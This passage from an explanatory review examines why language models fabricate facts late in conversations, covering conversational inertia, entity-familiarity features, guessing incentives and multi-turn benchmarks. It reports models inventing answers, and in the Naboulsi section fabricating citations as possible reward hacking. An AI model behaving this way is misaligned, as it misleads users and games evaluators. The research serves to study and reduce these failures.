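Research on agents provides a possible mechanism. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents tend to treat their own earlier replies as examples to follow, whether or not those replies were good. They call this conversational inertia.

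They looked for it in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. When plotted, the weights formed diagonal lines. The tenth token of a new reply, for instance, drew disproportionately on tokens around the tenth position in each earlier reply, as if the model were copying its old text.

To measure this, Wan and colleagues averaged the attention weights in the network's final layer over all its attention heads, which are parallel units that each compute their own weights. They then calculated the share of attention that went to the developer's instructions, user messages, earlier replies and the current reply. For the diagonal, they counted only attention to tokens within five places of the matching position in an earlier reply. As the conversation grew longer, the share going to earlier replies rose steadily, while the share going to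 user messages stayed about the same.

Wan and colleagues showed the effect on behaviour in a maze experiment. They always started the agent from the same square but gave it a history of either efficient moves (left, left, up, up) or back-and-forth moves (right, left, right, left). The agent did much worse after the back-and-forth history, even when it could see only the last six rounds. The four opening moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the agent had added more poor moves of its own. It reached the goal in only 2 of 64 attempts in that setting, compared with 21 when the software cleared almost the whole history at regular intervals.

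A step to the right is not a claim, so the agent had nothing to defend. The maze is therefore better evidence of imitation than experiments with wrong answers, where imitation is hard to separate from defending an earlier claim. However, the efficient opening passed through more of the maze, so the agent may have learned more from it about where the walls were.

Across eight games and simulated tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. Wan and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the actions it chose with a shorter history over those it chose with a longer one. Its full-history score rose to 59.0, and diagonal attention fell more than overall attention to earlier replies did. Wan and colleagues note that this does not prove that diagonal attention causes the poor performance.

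*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result. Agents playing simple games tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their input, and reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

This setting is very different from a chatbot inventing an exhibition. Agents often write in a fixed format, so the tenth word of one reply may serve the same function as the tenth word of the last, which is much less true of answers to factual questions. Wan and colleagues also measured whether their agents completed tasks, not whether they admitted to lacking information. The models were small (Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off, Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini).

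*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) tested several models on irrelevant search results, where the right move was to search again. Almost all the models did about 15 to 30% better when the results appeared as neutral reference material than when they appeared as the product of the agent's own search. The agents may have been standing by their own choices, as in the first view, or continuing a pattern in the record of their earlier actions.

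## Third view: recognising the subject suppresses "I don't know"

If a user asks a chat model about a basketball player who doesn't exist, the model will often reply that it has no information on anyone by that name, so something in the model must register that the name is unfamiliar. The third view holds that this check is too coarse because it only detects whether the model recognises the subject, and that a model that does will answer whether or not it has learned the particular fact.

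On this view, training a text predictor to behave as a chatbot gives it a tendency to decline to answer, which is active at the start of every reply. Recognising a name weakens that tendency, even though the name may be nearly all the model knows about the person. The model then begins an answer, and if it lacks the fact, it supplies something of the right kind, such as a German city as the location of a German illustrator's exhibition.

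This suppression would affect follow-ups especially. A model that recognises the name in an opening question such as "Who was Tilda Brennecke?" usually knows the answer too. A follow-up asks for something more obscure about the same person, so the model still recognises the name but is less likely to know the answer. The conversation history might even make her seem more familiar, because by the third turn it contains two correct statements about her.

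If this view is right, the chatbot could invent the exhibition even when that question comes first in a new conversation. But if the user switched at the third turn to an illustrator the chatbot had never come across, it should decline to answer, even though it had just answered two questions.

### Features for known and unknown names

The evidence comes from inside the models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. A single number in the list seldom means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large stock:

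**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + … + **b**

Here **x** is the list of activations, each **d** is a pattern, each *a* is the strength of that pattern, and **b** is a constant. The training penalises the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. The patterns, or features, often correspond to something a person can name. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of one pattern to **x**, then observe how the reply changes.

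In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active at the end of known and unknown names, and chose the features that separated the two most reliably across all four types. One feature responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

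The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined some of them without any steering. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% and also made the model decline a question about a well-known player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

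The more relevant test for the third view is the opposite one, in which the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. In one example, this led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a sense of unfamiliarity causes refusals and weaker evidence that a sense of familiarity prevents them.

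The autoencoders were trained on the base model, the version before chat training, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have used a recognition signal that already existed. The signal also affected recall. Steering a known name towards "unknown" made the attention heads that fetch facts about names attend to that name less.

Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by whether the model could recall much about them, not by whether it could recall the fact in the question. They dropped the entities for which the model got exactly one fact right, which would have been the closest to an illustrator about whom it can recall very little.

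### Declining as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how these parts fit together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model. A circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it has too little information. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit this circuit, and the model answers. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

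The default appears to be specific to the chatbot role. The same model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt was not formatted as a conversation.

Anthropic reports that the circuit can also misfire without intervention, when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In a slightly different case, closer to a follow-up, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The answer was a sensible guess that clearly drew on information about his field. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined without any suppression when asked about a less well-known researcher.

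This is the best evidence for the third view, because the model knew something true about the subject and lacked only the detail. However, it is one example, and the researchers needed strong interventions to get their results. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

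### Models that answer by default

Some models have the recognition signal but hardly ever decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. When a famous and an invented name were paired at random, simple measures of the activations just before the reply ranked the two correctly 95 to 100% of the time. They separated famous names from real but obscure ones about as well.

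In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, the models declined twice and hedged once. They barely had a tendency to decline, so recognising a name cannot have suppressed it.

Recognition was also a poor guide to accuracy. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. The counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19, from the smallest model to the largest, although even the smallest model's activations clearly distinguished famous names from invented ones. Some of the failures were due to strict grading, which could mark a cut-off answer wrong. But the small models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly and then inventing achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Brennecke's silver medal is the same kind of error, though here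 the true and false claims came in a single reply.

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered twelve models, of which only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer to any extent without steering. Steering it away from familiarity raised its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero, which supports the third view much more strongly than the slight drop in Gemma 2.

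Without steering, the familiarity signal explained only part of Gemma-4-12B's behaviour. The famous athletes it declined to discuss were mostly those with weaker familiarity signals. Among obscure and invented athletes, however, the strength of the signal hardly predicted which questions it would decline. Activations in later layers predicted these refusals well, so something besides the familiarity signal must also affect whether the model declines.

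Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the reverse of the proposed default in Qwen3-1.7B. The model responded to 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that had probably been in its training data. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. The date, more than any lack of recognition, seems to have triggered the refusals.

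Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Gemma 2 and Claude as models that decline by default, and suggests that this default depends on the training that follows the initial text prediction. The comparison with Claude is weak, because Llama's refusals could also be a response to dates. Still, recognition can suppress "I don't know" only in a model whose developer taught it to say "I don't know".

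### What else affects the decision to decline

Steering experiments can also show whether "I don't know" has a mechanism of its own. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared "I don't know" responses with refusals of harmful requests. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions, two that a model should decline and two matching ones that it should answer. One question to decline might ask for a fictional person's phone number, and the other for a real person's private number.

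For each type of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between questions the model should decline and their answerable counterparts, which gives a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between the directions for different types peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The types differed mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and only then the reason for it. They kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so the result describes clear cases better than doubtful ones.

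Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. To isolate missing knowledge, they changed only the name in a question, for instance replacing the title in "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with that of an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, adding the resulting direction to the activations made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made it abstain less. The directions for missing knowledge and safety had a similarity of 0.19, much lower than in the other study, though this may be partly because they came from different layers.

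Even this limited overlap affected behaviour. When the researchers asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall such a character. After they subtracted the safety direction, it called her one of the main characters and named an invented actress.

Both studies suggest that a familiar name is one of several things that can weaken a general tendency to decline to answer. If so, a run of earlier answers might also weaken it, though neither study tested this. The second and third views would then describe two influences on one mechanism.

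Such directions may also control less than the term "decision" implies. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, up to 100% of its replies began with typical refusal wording. Only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer, which seriously limits steering as a remedy. Pushing away from refusal turned most refusals into fabrications but barely changed correct answers. The direction controlled the opening words, but the rest of the reply depended mostly on whether the model had the fact.

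The question also affects whether a model fabricates an answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about invented subjects, divided equally among 15 relations such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. Fabrication rates varied with the relation. Recognition alone cannot explain this, because it would lead models to refuse any question about an unfamiliar name.

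Lu and colleagues could predict much of this variation from a property they call linearity. A relation is highly linear if one fixed formula turns the model's representation of any subject into something close to its representation of the answer. The country of a landmark scored 0.94 on their scale, and the chief executive of a company scored 0.62. The models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A formula that works for every landmark also gives a plausible country for one that doesn't exist. The correlations do not prove that linearity causes fabrication, but a model may be more likely to fabricate answers to some follow-ups about Brennecke than to others, however familiar her name is.

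### Obscure subjects and invented ones

The third view predicts that a little knowledge is worse than none. Fan and colleagues, whose multi-turn test appeared earlier, also ran a relevant test of 350 short, single questions. Half the art and research questions concerned invented artworks or papers, and the other half concerned real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The wording was otherwise the same. The remaining questions, on geography, history and science, concerned extremely obscure or invented facts.

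The models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item usually has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one often has some. Items with some trace fall in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", as would Brennecke, who has one line in a regional dictionary.

Another part of their explanation is that an obscure item has a real answer, which the model might guess by luck, so training that rewards correct guesses would encourage it to try. This is the fourth view, and it predicts the same pattern. The researchers did not examine activations, so they cannot tell whether familiarity suppressed abstention or the models guessed because training had rewarded correct guesses. Some of the invented titles may also have sounded made up.

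GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure items, whereas DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Fan and colleagues suspect that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. Reasoning could also give a model that recognises a name time to notice that it cannot recall the fact.

### From single questions to a conversation

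All of these recognition experiments used single questions, so applying their results to a third turn is an inference. Fan and colleagues report results by turn for multi-turn conversations, but they give no measure of how familiar each subject was to the model, so their results can't test that inference.

Recognition may also work differently in a conversation than in a single question. Researchers usually measured it at the name or at the end of a question containing the name. A follow-up such as "Where did she exhibit?" contains no name, so the model has to connect "she" with a name two turns back. The recognition signal might carry over in full, fade, or grow stronger because of the earlier replies. If it grows stronger, even an invented person could seem familiar to the model once the conversation has described her.

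A researcher with access to a model's activations could check this fairly directly by asking about Brennecke's exhibitions in a fresh conversation, after two correct answers about her, and after two correct answers about someone else. The researcher would measure the familiarity signal and the fabrication rate each time. If both rose together only after the answers about Brennecke, the earlier answers would be acting through recognition. If both were already high in the fresh conversation, the earlier answers would have contributed little to the fabrication.

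## Fourth view: training rewards guessing, whatever came before

According to the fourth view, developers train and test language models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so a model tends to guess when it lacks a fact. On this view, the earlier turns matter little, and fabrications become more common late in a conversation because the harder questions come late.

### Why a text predictor makes things up

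*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot using example conversations, human preferences and reinforcement learning.

The first part shows that pretraining would lead to some false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true. The proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Half the statements to be sorted are true and come from the training text, and half are random but plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

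share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, the last two terms are small. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Spelling follows patterns, so a model sorts it well and makes few mistakes. But if the training text never gives someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the true date from the others.

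For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. The line about Brennecke's father probably appears only once in the training text, and a text with many such lines is usually missing many other facts.

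A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text. The result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and post-training could in principle remove the errors.

### When a guess pays

The second part of the argument is about why post-training has not stopped models from guessing. Most tests mark an answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

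Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = *p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means *p*(1 + λ) > λ, or

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

Suppose the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right about who Brennecke was, 60% about who taught her and 15% about Leipzig.

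| Penalty λ | Answer if *p* is above | Expected score, who she was (90%) | Expected score, who taught her (60%) | Expected score, Leipzig (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −2.40 |

With no penalty, the chatbot should answer all three questions. With a penalty of 1 it should decline the third, and with a penalty of 3 it should also decline the second, which it would in fact have answered correctly. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

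The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong, so it scores higher if only correct answers count. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%.

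They also stated the scoring rule in the question for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores and would have done better to decline every question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applied penalties of 1 and 2 to older SimpleQA results for eight models, and all eight would have scored higher by declining every question. GPT-4o ranked second in accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only about a quarter of the questions.

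### From test scores to training

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for test scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they do not show experimentally that this causes fabrication. Because a test score is not a training reward, claims about the rewards developers use in training need separate evidence.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for such evidence in open models at different stages of training. He wrote down his predictions in advance, then asked 12 versions of the models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

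An evaluator that counts citations without checking them would encourage this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, and it scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output cited more. This could also help explain Brennecke's silver medal, since a reader who likes detailed answers might give extra credit for it, even though a test of the city alone would not.

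Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. He also notes that the models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources. He answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would require changing the reward during training.

### Harder questions can look like snowballing

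Because follow-ups tend to get harder, errors can rise from turn to turn even if earlier turns have no effect. In an invented example, a researcher collects 200 three-turn conversations, half about famous painters and half about obscure illustrators. The model's chance of fabricating depends only on the question, and each turn has at most one fabrication.

| Fabrications | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
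|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations about famous painters | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 conversations about obscure illustrators | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Share of all 200 | 5% | 30% | 50% |

The rate rises tenfold, which looks like snowballing, but the example is designed so that one fabrication never leads to another. The researcher compares the 60 conversations with a fabrication at turn 2 with the 140 without one. The model fabricates at turn 3 in 42 of the first group (70%) and 58 of the second (41%), only because the first group contains more obscure illustrators. If the third questions were asked in fresh conversations, the rate would still be 50%.

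*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar within single replies. When GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people, the share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. The researchers tested three possible causes.

To test whether errors led to more errors, they made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. The share of supported facts in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the rest of the biography, the share was 91.2%, slightly higher than the 90.8% after the original sentence. They then tested the effect of length by placing a section of 100 to 500 words on the person's early life before a fixed-length section on their career. Accuracy in the career section barely changed.

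The third possible cause was that the model was running out of facts it knew well. GPT-4o was less accurate when it wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life than when it divided them between two parts. For early life and career, 86.0% of its facts were supported when it wrote about only one part, compared with 88.3% when it wrote about both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this third cause was the main one.

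This is good evidence for the difficulty argument, though it comes from one model and covers only single replies. It does not contradict the prime-number experiment, because GPT-4's wrong answer there needed a false factorisation to support it, while a wrong birth date seldom needs any further false claim.

### Guessing on the first question

If incentives are enough to explain fabrication, models should also guess when there is no conversation history. *AbstentionBench* tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17, then made three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science questions and leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

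The models recognised almost all the unanswerable questions in a dataset of known unknowns, but almost none in a medical dataset that left out patient details. On average, Llama 3.1 models abstained about equally well whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the chat models each was built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models gave more correct answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes inventing the missing information.

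The researchers also followed one model family, Tülu 3, through post-training. Abstention generally improved while the models learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. This fits the fourth view well, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward caused the drop. But that stage also introduced new training data, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect.

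Newer studies mostly agree about reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in open models from six families. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice that information was missing. In a test of robot planning, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 abstained less when it reasoned more, and that model size made little difference. But GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning in the test of obscure and invented items described earlier.

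The latest models differ widely in how readily they guess. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an explicit option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, while the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

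That small rise is hard to interpret, because a model that does not know the answer has good reason to abstain in both versions. But Terra and Sol behave as right-or-wrong grading would encourage, while Astra behaves very differently. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removed correct options, and the Qwen models still answered 90 to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17 to 54% of them, depending on the subject.

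### What incentives leave unexplained

Supporters of the other views can accept nearly all of this. Incentives explain why models guess in general, but not why a model responds differently to the same final question after different histories, as GPT-4o-mini did depending on whether the earlier questions were answerable. The proofs by Kalai and colleagues allow the prompt to be any text, including earlier turns, but they do not predict how those turns change how likely a model is to guess.

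If λ is 0, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right, so the conversation history cannot make it more willing to answer. But many models do decline some questions, which means that they behave as if wrong answers carried some penalty. A history of successful answers could make these models more willing to answer, either by raising their apparent chance of being right or by making the penalty seem smaller. Suppose training has led the chatbot to answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above 50%. Two correct answers about Brennecke could raise its estimate for Leipzig from 40% to 55%, and it would then answer, even though the earlier answers contain no information about where she exhibited.

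## Does a correct first answer do harm, or only a wrong one?

The four views disagree most about what happens after a correct first answer. If models fabricate to fit earlier mistakes, the chatbot's correct answer about who Tilda Brennecke was should do no harm and might help. If answering sets a pattern, a correct answer should do about as much harm as a wrong one. If training has taught models to guess, neither kind of answer should matter much. Two large tests of multi-turn conversation bear on this, and the researchers in both cases blame errors in the conversation history.

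### Replacing the model's replies with verified ones

For *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 801 questions on medicine, finance and law that each need about a paragraph to answer. They asked every question twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. Human annotators reviewed and rewrote the earlier questions so that they led naturally to the last one, and the model under test wrote its own replies to them. The final question is the same both times, so a difference between the two scores cannot be explained by later questions being harder.

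A program split each final reply into separate statements, and a second program judged whether a reference answer supported each statement, contradicted it or did neither. (The second program's labels matched human ones fairly well, with an agreement score of 83.6%.) The main measure combines precision, the share of the reply's statements that the reference answer supports, with recall, the share of the required facts that the reply covers:

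factual score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer has 5 facts and a reply makes 20 statements, 4 of which match 4 of those facts. Precision is 20%, recall is 80% and the factual score is 32%. If the model adds 20 more statements that are not in the reference answer, the factual score drops to 18%, even if all of them are true. An invented silver medal would lower the factual score in the same way. The hallucination score uses the same formula but counts contradictions instead of support, so the invented medal would raise that score only if the reference answer contradicted the claim.

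Most models had lower factual scores and higher hallucination scores at the end of a conversation, though the changes were sometimes small. Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, and its hallucination score rose from 3.5% to 3.8%. The number of tokens it used per correct fact also rose, from 367 to 544, so some of the factual decline may come from wordier replies rather than more mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the test, was among the best in both settings. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage.

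To find the cause, Chen and colleagues first varied the number of turns and, separately, how much history Qwen-2.5-7B could see. Longer histories made replies less efficient, but factual scores fell only slightly and hallucination scores showed no clear relation to length. The researchers then tested the content of the history. For 100 of the finance questions, they wrote correct answers to all the earlier questions by hand, with the help of search engines, and replaced the model's own replies with them. With these correct answers in its history, the model did better on the final question than it had with its own replies or with no history at all.

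So a correct history can help. But these answers may have contained facts that Qwen-2.5-7B could not have supplied itself, in which case they worked much like a retrieved document. When the chatbot says that Brennecke drew the plates for a guide to the Harz, its answer gives it no new information. The researchers' answers were probably also tidier than Qwen's, and the model may have copied their style. Comparing the model's own correct replies with its incorrect ones would avoid both problems. Finance was also a field where Qwen's own history had done little visible damage, with a hallucination score of 2.3% for questions asked on their own and 2.1% in conversation.

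A second experiment used GPT-4o and 85 questions that it had answered well when asked each one alone, with a factual score of at least 60% and no contradictions. The researchers kept the final question and changed only the turn before it, which was either true but unrelated to the question, false and unrelated, or false and related. In Brennecke's case, a related error might be calling her a sculptor, and an unrelated one a false statement about tax law. Factual scores fell and hallucination scores rose from each version to the next, and the related errors did by far the most damage.

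The researchers had picked questions with a hallucination score of zero, so the score could only go up. Some of the rise might have appeared if GPT-4o had answered the same questions again with no history. The comparison between the three histories still holds because they all used the same 85 questions. A more serious gap for judging correct first answers is that none of the three histories was both true and related, as the Brennecke conversation is.

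Chen and colleagues also examined ordinary runs, in which they changed nothing. Conversations with more accurate replies in the middle tended to have more accurate final answers, with a correlation of 0.36 for factual scores and 0.25 for hallucination scores. Squaring these correlations shows that the middle and final scores share about 13% and 6% of their variation. Even that overlap could come from the subject, because a model that has learned a financial rule well will tend to answer every question about it well.

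### Rising rates in law, falling rates in programming

Fan and colleagues also attribute later mistakes to earlier ones, but they followed each three-turn conversation from start to finish and did not ask its last question again without the earlier turns. In law, research and medicine, they checked up to five claims from each reply in 100 conversations, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. In programming, they checked all 600 replies from 200 conversations for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist.

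| Hallucination rate over three turns | Average | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% |

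These models are all from 2025. Web search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine, and its rate in programming rose slightly.

The rates generally rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine and fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier errors. They attribute the fall to the questions, since programming conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. But changes in the questions could also raise the rate in other fields. In law, the researchers told the model that wrote the follow-ups to make them specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and a model is likely to lack the knowledge to answer specific legal questions. We therefore can't tell from the rates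 by turn how much of the rise came from earlier errors and how much from the questions.

More direct evidence comes from the research conversations, where they counted how many of the false references in a model's first reply turned up again later. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 34 of 166 did (20.5%), compared with 10 of 256 for Opus 4.5 (3.9%) and 16 of 433 for DeepSeek-Reasoner (3.7%). Across all seven models counted, the total was 137 of 1,860 (7.4%).

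These repeats show that some false references reappear in later replies, but not that the conversation history caused them to. A model that has learned to attach the wrong authors to a paper may do so again in a fresh conversation. There is also no matching figure for correct references, which may reappear as often or more often. The percentages are shares of the first turn's errors, so they don't measure how many of the later errors were repeats. If each of Opus 4.5's two later turns contained as many false references as its first, the ten repeated ones could account for at most 4% of the false references in those later turns. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives about 20%.

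Early errors could also have more influence than these counts show, because an error can mislead a model without the model citing it again. The counts also leave out real sources that a model described wrongly, which was a more common failure. In the research field, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims failed because of the reference, and 83.9% failed because the source did not support the model's description of it.

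All of this concerns first answers that were wrong or partly wrong. In law, about 55% of Opus 4.5's claims were correct. If the errors were independent, a reply with five claims would be entirely correct only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The test therefore contains few conversations that begin as well as Brennecke's. It also cannot show whether models became less willing to decline, because the program that extracted the claims had instructions to skip expressions of uncertainty.

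### Right at first, then wrong, within one reply

An older study measured how correct and incorrect facts line up inside a single reply. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, write biographies of 500 people. They split each biography into individual facts, checked them, and asked how cleanly the right facts came before the wrong ones. For a text with *N* facts, each possible split after fact *k* gets a value:

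D(*k*) = ½ × (share of the first *k* facts that are right + share of the remaining *N* − *k* facts that are wrong)

The drift score is the highest value among all splits that leave a minimum number of facts on each side, and the split with that value is the drift point. If all the right facts come before all the wrong ones, the score is 1.

Suppose the chatbot writes nine claims about Brennecke, and a checker marks them, in order, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. There are six places to split this sequence in two while leaving at least two claims on each side.

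| Split after fact | Right facts before it | Wrong facts after it | D(*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 7 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.54 |

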